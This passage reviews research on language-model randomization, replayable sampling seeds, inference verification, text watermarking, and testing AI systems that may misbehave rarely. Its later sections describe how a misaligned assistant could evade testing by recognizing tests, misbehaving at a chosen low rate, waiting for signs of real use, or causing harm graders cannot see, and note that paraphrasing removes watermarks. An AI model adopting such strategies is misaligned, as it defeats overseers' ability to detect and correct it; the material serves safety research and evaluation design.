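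Gemma and Qwen balanced the letters within each sequence to match the stated odds, rather than making each choice independently. At even odds, all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48. An opponent who knows this pattern can work out the tenth choice from the first nine. When the named letter had a probability of one third, 44 of Gemma's 48 sequences contained it exactly three times. When the odds were uneven, the other four models mostly kept picking the more likely letter.

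Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections when they asked for several answers in one reply. The first answer was almost always the more likely one, and the second often compensated for it. In sets of ten answers, the totals varied much less than they would with independent draws.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had pairs of models play 50 rounds of matching pennies and told them that the equilibrium was 50:50. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones came very close to these frequencies, but they did it by alternating. In some runs with the sampling randomness switched off, one player won every round while both showed perfect equilibrium frequencies. (Foster cites an earlier version of the paper for the claim that models settle on nearly pure actions in matching pennies. In the current version, only the smallest model leans that way.)

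### A random-number tool

In another set of trials, Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt said they could use it if they found it useful and left them to decide what to do with the number.

In the stated-odds task, the models used the tool in at least 99.5% of decisions, usually by choosing the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability. The average error fell from 15–19 points to 1–3, about what perfect play would produce in samples of this size. With the tool, the models can follow odds that someone else has chosen.

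The game was harder because the models had to choose the odds themselves. The first three columns below are for Row at k = 8, where the equilibrium is to play Top 50% of the time. The last two show how much an informed opponent gains over the equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Used the tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
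|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 95% | 55% | 98% | 26% | not measurable |
| Luna | 98% | 58% | 80% | 24% | not measurable |
| Nemotron | 97% | 53% | 92% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen | 99% | 74% | 55% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini | 99% | 78% | 38% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma | 99.7% | 99% | 1% | 24% | 11% |

Gemma, Gemini and Qwen used the tool mainly when there was no reason to prefer either action. Gemma drew a number in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 2% at k = 8. Similarly, the causal theorist facing the Adversarial Offer was willing to toss a coin only if the two boxes looked equally good. Nemotron used the tool nearly every time but made a different mistake, playing Left as Column 31% of the time at k = 8 instead of 12.5%.

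To measure the opponent's gain, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves. Foster used one half to find the single action that would have earned an opponent the most, and the other half to measure what that action would have earned. Using separate halves keeps the opponent from getting credit for fitting chance patterns.

Without the tool, the opponent gained most against Nemotron because it tended to choose whichever option came first. As Column at k = 8, Nemotron played Left about 90% of the time when Left came first. A Row player who knew this could play Top and average nearly four times the equilibrium payoff.

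With the tool, the opponent still gained between 4% and 14% against four of the models. For the other two, the data can't rule out gains of up to 14% (Haiku) and 18% (Luna) by an opponent who knows their exact odds. Luna's estimated loss was 3.7%, almost the same as Qwen's 3.9%, but Luna's margin of error includes zero because it gave only a quarter as many replies.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) had also separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. In Yang's game, each player has seven horses of different speeds and uses each one once. The faster horse wins a point in each round. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, because no order of horses does better than any other against a player who does this. In each round, the system suggested a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore.

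Of the five models, the stronger ones followed the suggestions more often when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium. The weaker ones kept using their own strategies even then, and one of them always sent out its fastest horse early. Strong models also stopped randomizing against weak opponents and exploited those opponents' habits. The models were from early 2025, and each pair played only ten tournaments.

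Yang and Foster agree that a source of randomness doesn't help a model that doesn't use it. Foster therefore suggests giving the model both the odds and a source of randomness whenever someone knows the right odds. For a patrol, a program like ARMOR could both calculate the odds and make the draw, so the model wouldn't have to randomize anything.

### Randomness without a tool

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a prompt that helps a model do better without a tool. The prompt tells the model to write a random string first and then use it to choose. Suppose the model must pick heads with probability 30% and writes "k7Zp". The standard character codes are 107, 55, 90 and 112, which add up to 364. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 4. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 mean heads and the rest mean tails, the model picks tails.

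Adding up the codes of many characters removes most of the bias in each one. Suppose each character independently has a 90% chance of having an even code. The sum of 20 such codes is even with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8²⁰, or about 50.6%. The characters that a model writes aren't fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that other ways of combining them still work if no character is too predictable from the ones before it.

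The method greatly reduced the error in nearly all of their tests on five models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length, were nearly as accurate as a pseudorandom generator. Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns, with 100 games per match. The model roughly broke even when it used a string, did worse when it was only told to choose at random, and lost consistently when it could play as it liked.

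These results seem to contradict Jang and colleagues, who conclude that walking a model through a sampling procedure can't fix the problem. Their step-by-step prompts barely changed GPT-4o's error, while Misaki and Akiba cut it by about 70% to 90% in the same model. This is probably because Jang and colleagues' procedure depends on a single random number from the model, which is heavily biased. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of requests for a random number from 1 to 100. Misaki and Akiba's string spreads the choice over many characters, so no single bias decides the result.

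Foster's models also often described the result of an imagined draw. By a keyword count, about 82% of Nemotron's replies in the stated-odds task and 65% of Gemma's did so, yet these models almost always gave the likelier letter. Foster's finding that models can't follow stated odds without a tool therefore applies to what they do unprompted.

With the string method, models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong, and a model that uses only the first character of its string keeps that character's bias. The string also comes from the model's own sampler, so it provides no secrecy against an observer who can reproduce the sampler's draws.

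Small models can improve with training. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that gave heads a 68% probability when told to give it 0.5%. The best remedy they found without training removed only 19% of the model's error across their tests.

Their training method samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rewards each answer by twice the difference between its target probability and its frequency among the others. If heads should come up 30% of the time but makes up half of the other answers, an answer of heads scores −0.4 and an answer of tails scores +0.4. Training lowered the probability of heads in the first example to 4%, which is much closer to the target but still eight times as high. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also reports that training on artificial distributions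 helps models with ones they haven't seen.

### How people compare

People are also poor at mixing. Foster summarizes the research as showing that laboratory groups often come close to the equilibrium frequencies overall, but their individual members don't. Tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who have long practice and a lot at stake, come closer.

Language models show some human biases more strongly than people do. When people make up a series of coin tosses, more than 80% of the series begin with heads. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that Llama-3 produced heads in all 660 single tosses at temperatures up to 1.

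People tend to spread their bets in proportion to the odds when they should always bet on the more likely outcome, but the models in Foster's task stuck to the more likely outcome despite instructions to spread their choices. Some people will pay for randomness, as Ahmed's traveller does. Foster cites an experiment in which 29% of subjects paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin choose between two lotteries.

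### One bias in many copies

In Osborne's population, each player always shows the same side of the coin, but an opponent can infer little about the next player from the last one. This protects people whose habits differ from each other's, though it wouldn't have helped Goeree and Holt's subjects, nearly all of whom played Top.

Copies of one language model have the same weights, so they tend to share habits. Foster compared separate replies to the same prompt as if each came from a different user's agent. Two copies of the same model, playing as Row at k = 8 with reasoning and no tool, chose the same action 90% to 99% of the time. Copies playing the equilibrium mix would have agreed half the time.

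An opponent can therefore study one copy and use the results against the others. If a thousand firms each play him only once, he can still combine those rounds into one long record. If the model is sold to the public, he can question it before he plays any of them. He may not need many answers. In Foster's test, the opponent chose its action after seeing only 5 replies to each prompt from the commercial models and 20 from the others.

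The opponent may still need to know roughly what the other side's prompt says. Row's preference for Top at k = 8 hardly depended on the wording, so an opponent could exploit it without seeing the prompt. An opponent could exploit the habit of choosing the first action at k = 2 only if it knew the order of the actions. Foster leaves open whether such biases persist in real use and whether opponents would learn to exploit them.

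A random-number tool makes the copies' draws independent if they use it. When the tool was available, copies of Haiku, Luna and Nemotron playing Row at k = 8 agreed about half the time, while copies of Gemma, which rarely used it, still agreed 98% of the time. But the tool doesn't correct errors in the odds. An opponent who learns from one copy of Nemotron that it plays Left too often as Column has the same advantage against every other copy that does so.

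## When the overseer can replay a language model's random draws

An opponent who questions one copy of a language model can learn how likely it is to make each choice, but not what another copy will draw next. The company that runs the model can repeat the draws if it has kept the seed. It can also check whether a given reply came from the model.

### Picking one of three words

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Tomorrow will be", and gives "sunny" a probability of 50%, "cloudy" 30% and "wet" 20%. The usual way to pick the word, by adding noise to each score and taking the highest total, is the *Gumbel-max* method. From the seed, a generator produces a number u between 0 and 1 for each word. The sampler converts it to −ln(−ln u), which statisticians call Gumbel noise, and multiplies it by the temperature. At temperature 1, the natural logarithm of a word's probability can serve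 as its score:

| Word | Probability | Score | u | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 50% | −0.69 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.74 |
| cloudy | 30% | −1.20 | 0.70 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| wet | 20% | −1.61 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −1.24 |

The sampler outputs "cloudy", although "sunny" was more likely. At a temperature of 0.4, the same random numbers would have given "sunny", because the noise would have had less effect.

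The method gives the right odds because it is equivalent to a race between alarm clocks, one for each word. A word's clock rings after −ln u divided by the word's probability, in minutes, and the word with the highest total is always the one whose clock rings first. Here the clocks ring after 2.1, 1.2 and 3.5 minutes. Doubling a word's probability halves its average wait, and over many seeds each word's clock rings first in proportion to the word's probability.

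Karvonen and colleagues note that some software, such as Hugging Face's, draws a single number instead. It might pick "sunny" if the number is at most 0.5, "cloudy" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "wet" if it is higher. The odds are the same, but a given seed can lead to a different word. Anyone replaying a draw therefore has to know the seed, the sampling method and the temperature.

### What three observers can predict

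A user who estimates the odds of "sunny" from 100 replies will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Someone with the model's weights can calculate the exact odds in one run. But neither can do better than guessing "sunny", which is right half the time. If every word had these odds, they would guess a 20-word reply correctly about once in a million tries.

Someone with a language model's weights and random seed can work out its words in advance. In a blog post on decision theory, faabian observes that having both makes a predictor perfect, so a language model could face a real version of Newcomb's problem. In practice, the prediction is only nearly perfect.

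### Why the same seed can give a different reply

Even with the same seed, the scores can vary slightly from run to run, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

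Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced differences between repeated runs mainly to the way servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software changes the order of its additions with the size of the batch. An identical batch would give an identical result, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips, which do thousands of additions in parallel and might finish them in any order.

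The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0, where the seed doesn't matter. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once two replies differ by a token, the model is continuing different texts, so the replies diverge further. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of chips also affect replies, and that models that reason at length are especially sensitive, since an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

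Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the parts of the software that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Engineers have since made the fix faster and put it into general use. The team behind SGLang, a widely used program for running models, cut the slowdown from about 62% to 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *Vosti* (2026), which attempts a mathematical proof that a system always repeats its replies, lists SGLang, the similar program vLLM and the Chinese lab DeepSeek among those that have put repeatable modes into production. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a complete set of programs that apply the fix with very little loss of speed.

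Other researchers keep the arithmetic unchanged and control how the server groups its work. *LLM-42* (2026) has the server generate tokens at full speed, recompute them in groups of a fixed size before the user sees them, and go back wherever the two versions differ. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for any request that has to be repeatable. An overseer who can set up the same batch again can then reproduce the reply, but the reply may change if the batch size does.

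### Checking a provider's work

Many companies sell access to the same openly available models, and a customer can't easily tell whether a provider is running the advertised one. A provider could round the weights to fewer digits to save money, or make an honest mistake. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the sampler from picking the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

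Their method, Token-DiFR, uses the seed to check a provider's replies:

1. The provider writes a reply with a known seed. The software must let the customer set the seed for each request.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model. Because the whole text is already there, the copy can score all the tokens at once, which is often three to five times faster than writing them.
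3. For each token, the verifier adds the noise from the same seed and finds the token that should have won.
4. If the provider's token differs, the verifier records how far its total falls short of the winner's.
5. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with that of honest providers.

In the weather example, the gap is zero if the provider reports "cloudy" and 0.57 if it reports "sunny". Rounding normally changes the winner only when two totals are nearly tied, so honest providers have few nonzero gaps, and most of those are small.

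More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. In tests on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the method distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It also caught a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a simulated bug that chose 1 token in 100 regardless of the model's probabilities. Subtler changes took several thousand tokens to detect, because even a tampered model often produces the correct token more than 95% of the time.

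Cheating is much harder when the verifier knows the seed. A verifier without it can still check whether the reply's tokens have about the right probability on average. But when Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a cheaper model's temperature to make this average look right, that check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the change.

The method works best when the verifier uses the same chips and software as the provider. On one model, after the researchers allowed for the differences between two types of chip, the standard version could no longer reliably detect the change in temperature or the mildest sampling fault. They haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the next few tokens. Customers of openly available models can already check replies at temperature 0 without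 a seed, but a dishonest provider could run the model correctly only at that setting.

### Matching every digit

A later method needs no allowance for rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce the calculations of ordinary software exactly if it knows the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the provider divided the work among chips, and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. Exact reproduction failed for a few models whose software let parallel additions finish in any order.

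The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The program doesn't yet handle models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most leading models do. It also covers only the calculation of the scores, so the verifier still needs the seed to check the draw.

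Cankaya considers rival countries that agree to limit AI development but don't trust each other's records. If a fraction p of the records are false, an inspector who rechecks k of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding a false record, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

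An inspector who requires replayed results to match exactly can use rounding errors as evidence. These errors depend on the chip, the software and the batch size, so a provider that secretly added work to a batch would usually change them. Software that always adds numbers in the same order makes replies easier to repeat, but it also removes this trace of the batch size. An inspector looking for unreported work might therefore prefer ordinary software.

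None of this helps the customers of a company that keeps its weights secret, because they never have the weights, the full text that the model received, or the seed (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026). The company could instead supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the weights. But FlashProve, which *FlashProve-Next* calls the most efficient earlier system, takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process the input. Such systems also prove the calculation for a version of the model that works in whole numbers, so an honest company whose normal software rounds differently might be unable to prove a reply it really gave.

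### Draws that follow a secret key

A company can also choose its random numbers so that it can later recognize its own text without storing it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson describes such a *watermark*, which he designed while working at OpenAI. The sampler picks tokens by the Gumbel-max method, but it computes each u from a secret key, the candidate token and the few tokens before it. The function it uses is a keyed relative of a pseudorandom generator, so the numbers look random to anyone without the key. The watermark doesn't change the model's odds.

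The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes u for each token in the text. In text written without the key, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In watermarked text they tend to be high, because a high u makes a token more likely to be chosen. The usual score is the sum of −ln(1 − u) over all the tokens. In the example, "cloudy" has a u of 0.70 and adds 1.20 to the score.

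Ordinary text scores an average of 1 per token. If every token had the odds in the weather example, watermarked text would average about 1.78. A watermarked text of 100 tokens would then score about 178, while an ordinary one would score about 100, give or take 10.

The signal grows with the model's uncertainty about each word. A picked word that had probability 1/n adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n to the score on average, so a word with a probability of one half adds 1.5. A word that was certain adds 1, the same as ordinary text, because the sampler would have picked it whatever its random number was. If every choice were between one word at 99% and another at 1%, the average would be only about 1.05. The detector would then need nearly 11,000 tokens for the expected score to be five standard deviations above that of ordinary text, compared with about 40 at the odds in the weather example.

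A list of the first hundred prime numbers can't carry a watermark, because the question fully determines what a good model will write. Better models may leave less room for watermarks in general. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can also make their replies less varied. So the concentration on favourite answers that keeps models from following stated odds also makes their text harder to watermark.

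A prototype at OpenAI seemed to need only a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Because the score depends only on short runs of tokens, the watermark survives small edits, such as deleting a few words or reordering some sentences. Having another model rewrite the text, or translating it into another language and back, removes the watermark.

### Hiding the watermark completely

In the simplest version of this scheme, the same few tokens always produce the same random numbers. A user who repeatedly brought the model back to the same short passage might notice that it always continued the same way. Christ, Gunn and Zamir aimed to remove even this clue in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023).

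The sampler starts each reply with ordinary random draws and keeps count of the randomness it has used. A token with probability p adds −log₂ p bits, so "cloudy" adds about 1.7. Once the total is large enough, it uses the key and the text so far to generate the numbers for later tokens. Two replies almost never share such an unpredictable passage, so the numbers rarely repeat.

Christ and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time user can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, however many prompts he tries. Text written without knowledge of the key has a negligible chance of setting off the detector. But a reply generated with too little randomness carries no watermark. They show that some minimum of randomness is unavoidable, because if the model was certain to give a particular reply, any change to it would be noticeable. They also prove, under certain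 assumptions, that a determined user can always remove an undetectable watermark.

### Watermarks in use

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described by Dathathri and colleagues, chooses each token by a tournament. A secret key and the last four tokens determine several functions, each of which assigns every possible token a 0 or a 1. In a three-round tournament, the sampler draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher value under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second and third functions decide the next two rounds, and the winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

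The simplest detection score is the average of these values over the text, which is about one half for ordinary text. With the weather odds and one round, the two candidates are different words 62% of the time. When they differ, the winner's value is 1 in three cases out of four, which raises the average to about 0.66. With odds of 99 to 1, the candidates are nearly always the same word, and the average is only 0.505.

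When each match has two candidates, the tournament preserves the model's odds for each token, averaged over the random seeds. The tested version made different replies to the same prompt somewhat more alike than usual, so it falls short of Christ and colleagues' standard. In a live experiment with nearly 20 million replies from Google's Gemini, user feedback showed no loss of quality, and Google adopted the watermark for Gemini. It also released the tool as open source, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported.

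But few people can check for the watermark. Aaronson wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* in late 2025 that Google required people to apply for its detector and seldom gave them access. He said OpenAI had never deployed his own scheme, partly because it feared that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor. Teachers who wanted to know whether their students had used AI therefore got little help from either company.

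### Who should hold the seed

An overseer can benefit from a seed that opponents must never see, because he can wait until the game is over to look at it. For example, an auditor could check that airport police didn't keep redrawing their patrol schedule until they got one they liked. Before the draw, the police would seal a secret number in an envelope. The auditor would then name a second number, and the sum of the two would be the seed. The police couldn't steer the schedule because they had chosen their number before hearing the auditor's, and the auditor couldn't predict it because he hadn't seen theirs. After the patrols, he could open the envelope, run the program and check that the police had followed the draw.

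A device that measures physical noise has no seed to steal, but an auditor can't run this check on it. The auditor would have only a list of numbers and couldn't tell whether someone had thrown away earlier ones.

Repeatable draws also make AI systems easier to audit. Random choices that only the model controls can hide information from its overseer, but an overseer who can reproduce them can check every token against the seed. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of a thousand, an overseer with the seed can repeat that run and examine the model's calculations at each step, instead of rerunning the agent until it happens to do the same thing. If the agent searches the web or uses other programs, the overseer also has to record what they return, because the agent's behavior depends on it.

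## Testing an AI system that may misbehave only rarely

An overseer can replay a harmful run only after finding it. If a system misbehaves once in a thousand tasks, a company could run hundreds of tests and see nothing wrong. How much the company can infer from a clean record depends on why the misbehaviour is rare. A random bug turns up equally often in tests and in use, but a system that pursues its own goals may misbehave rarely because it would otherwise fail the tests.

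Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a company that has built a coding assistant and worries that it may write programs with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if they reveal no holes, and expects 10,000 uses after release. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. The analysis requires only that the assistant act as if it were choosing strategically, not that it have desires.

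### A simple safety argument

The simplest argument for releasing the assistant is based on the assumption that a misaligned one has an independent 1% chance of failing each task. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Since an aligned assistant always passes, the odds of misalignment fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000 if the assistant passes every test. A misaligned assistant that passed and was released would write about 100 insecure programs.

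The conclusion depends heavily on the 1% failure rate. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time passes the tests 37% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. With a failure rate of 0.01%, the probability falls only to 47.5%.

Kovařík and colleagues examine four other models, each of which drops an assumption of the simple argument.

| Model | Assumption it drops | What a misaligned assistant does |
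|---|---|---|
| The assistant recognizes every test | It behaves the same way in tests and in use | Passes every test and misbehaves afterwards |
| The assistant chooses its own failure rate | The rate is fixed and known | Fails about once in 1,000 tasks |
| Some tasks reveal whether they are tests | Tests and real tasks always look alike | May behave well until a task is certain to be real |
| The company can't see some kinds of harm | The company recognizes every failure | Does harm that the company can't see whenever it doesn't risk an open failure |

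### What a clean record guarantees

Suppose that the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks. If it always wrote insecure code, it would fail the first test. To do any harm after release, it has to misbehave only some of the time, with some probability p on each task. It then passes the tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and if the company releases it, it fails 10,000p times on average. The expected number of failures that the tests don't prevent is therefore

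10,000p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Failure rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Average failures if released | Expected undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 50 | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expected number is highest at p = 1/1001, where it is just under 3.7, because the derivative of the formula, 10,000(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹(1 − 1001p), is positive when p is below 1/1001 and negative when it is above. The company can rely on this limit without knowing p or the assistant's goals, and the limit applies equally to a random bug. An assistant that gained from each insecure program and was indifferent between writing secure code and not being released would choose p = 1/1001.

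When asked to do something only rarely, language models tend never to do it, so a present-day model might struggle to misbehave at random once in a thousand tasks. It could get the same result by misbehaving only on tasks with some rare feature, such as a prompt whose length is a multiple of 1,000 characters. If the company draws its tests from the same mix of tasks that users will bring, a test is as likely to have that feature as a real task, so the limit still holds.

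The limit applies to the average number of failures, so it doesn't rule out a high chance of at least one. An assistant that fails about once in 4,200 tasks has a 79% chance of passing all 1,000 tests and, if released, a 91% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses. The chance that it passes and then fails in use is therefore 72%. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, 1,000 clean tests are far from enough.

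The guarantee also weakens as the number of uses grows relative to the number of tests. When both numbers are large, the limit on expected failures is about 0.37 times the number of uses divided by the number of tests. After 1,000 tests, a product with a billion uses could have about 368,000 failures on average. To keep the expected number below one, the company would need more than a third as many tests as uses.

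Finally, the company must notice the failures. If its graders miss half of them at random, the limit doubles to 7.4. A strategic assistant would do better to choose the kinds of failure that the graders always miss, and no number of tests puts a limit on those. In the last of Kovařík and colleagues' models, a misaligned assistant never writes fully secure code, because it gets some benefit, at no risk, from harm that the company can't see.

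### An AI that can't remember its tests

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) describes an overseer who wants to hand a task to an AI that may be misaligned. She can't restrict its actions or punish it, but she can test it first and refuse to use it. The AI has *imperfect recall*, meaning it doesn't remember earlier tasks, so it can't tell whether the present one is a test or how many came before. An overseer can arrange this by running separate copies of the AI or resetting it after each task.

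A misaligned AI gains R if it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the overseer never uses it. Suppose she uses it only if it behaves well in all N tests. If it behaves well with probability g each time, it passes with probability gᴺ, and being in use is then worth R(1 − g) − g to it on average. The product of these two is largest when

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

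The table shows the results for R = 4.

| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well on each task | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% |
| 100 | 79% | less than 1 in 10 billion |

More tests therefore improve the AI's behaviour on each task and make the overseer more likely to catch the AI. Chen and colleagues call these effects *disciplining* and *screening*, respectively. The AI never behaves well more than 80% of the time, because if it did, real use would be worth less to it than never being used.

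How much tests deter an AI from misbehaving depends on what it gains from behaving well. If the coding assistant gained a thousandth as much from a secure program as from an insecure one, it would do best never to misbehave, because it would lose more by risking failure in the tests than it could gain by misbehaving. Chen and colleagues prove similar results for every AI that would rather be used and behave well than not be used.

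The overseer can sometimes do better by tolerating some bad behavior in tests than by demanding a clean record. Suppose a good action is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth -1. An AI that behaves well 80% of the time is then worth 0.6 per action on average, even if it is misaligned. She could run a very large number of tests and accept any AI that behaves well in slightly under 80% of them. A misaligned AI would then behave well just often enough to pass.

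This works only if she can commit to the cutoff. Once the AI behaves well enough to be worth using, she would want to use it regardless of the test results, and an AI that foresaw this would misbehave every time. Without commitment, she can do no better than if she could identify every misaligned AI and refuse to use it.

Chen and colleagues caution that the scheme suits only tasks that an overseer can simulate convincingly and grade reliably, and long-term planning may fail both conditions. *Friend or Foe* (2025) instead limits the harm a misaligned AI can do by controlling what it knows and how much it is allowed to decide, without trying to detect the misalignment.

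### When the system recognizes tests

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but the company had programmed them to start rejecting the cartridges months later. Kovařík and colleagues give both as examples of products whose tests revealed little about later behaviour. An AI system that recognizes every test can pass any number of them and then misbehave every time. (Tests can still show the least that a system is able to do, because it can't fake a skill it lacks.)

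Even unreliable recognition of tests weakens the guarantee. Suppose the coding assistant correctly identifies 90% of tests but also mistakes 30% of real tasks for tests. If it misbehaves only on tasks it takes to be real, it risks detection in about 100 tests instead of 1,000, but can still do harm in 7,000 of its 10,000 real tasks. The limit on expected undetected failures rises from 3.7 to about 26.

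Rare but unmistakable signs of real use are worse for the company. Chen and colleagues analyse a system that sometimes gets proof of whether it is being tested or used, and otherwise learns nothing. In the coding example, suppose one real task in 500 contains something that never appears in a test. The assistant's best strategy is then to misbehave only on those tasks, so it passes every test, however many the company runs, and misbehaves in about 20 of its 10,000 real uses.

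If tests give themselves away more often than real use does, a misaligned system has more reason to misbehave when it sees no sign either way. More tests then help, because some will lack the sign. Chen and colleagues also prove that enough tests will almost surely expose a misaligned AI that only gets ambiguous clues, provided that every clue it might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The proof assumes that the AI would rather go unused than be used and behave well.

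In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models recognize tests. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They asked a model up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. They report the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

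The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest, with GPT-5.4 at 0.83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87. Newer models have since been released, so the best figure today is probably higher. The hypothetical assistant that catches 90% of tests and wrongly flags 30% of real tasks would have an AUROC of 0.80, so the measured models are roughly accurate enough to weaken the guarantee severalfold.

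A system waiting for a safe moment to misbehave would need to be certain that a task is real, and the AUROC doesn't measure how often a model can be. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. They therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answered honestly. The choice of real transcripts also affects the scores. Every model found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

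Other methods examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity in six models, and they could tell test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) again found such recognition in a study of 37 open models.

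### Forecasting rare behaviour from probabilities

In all these models, the company sees only what the system does. A tester who can calculate the odds behind each choice could detect a 0.1% chance of failure in the first test, without waiting for a failure to occur.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures among many more queries than they test. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, by calculating that answer's probability from the model's token probabilities in a single run.

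A few queries usually account for most of the risk. If the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries is written as 10⁻ᵏ, k shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Here k shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is about 2%.

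Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set. They justified this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to transformed probabilities from all the queries.

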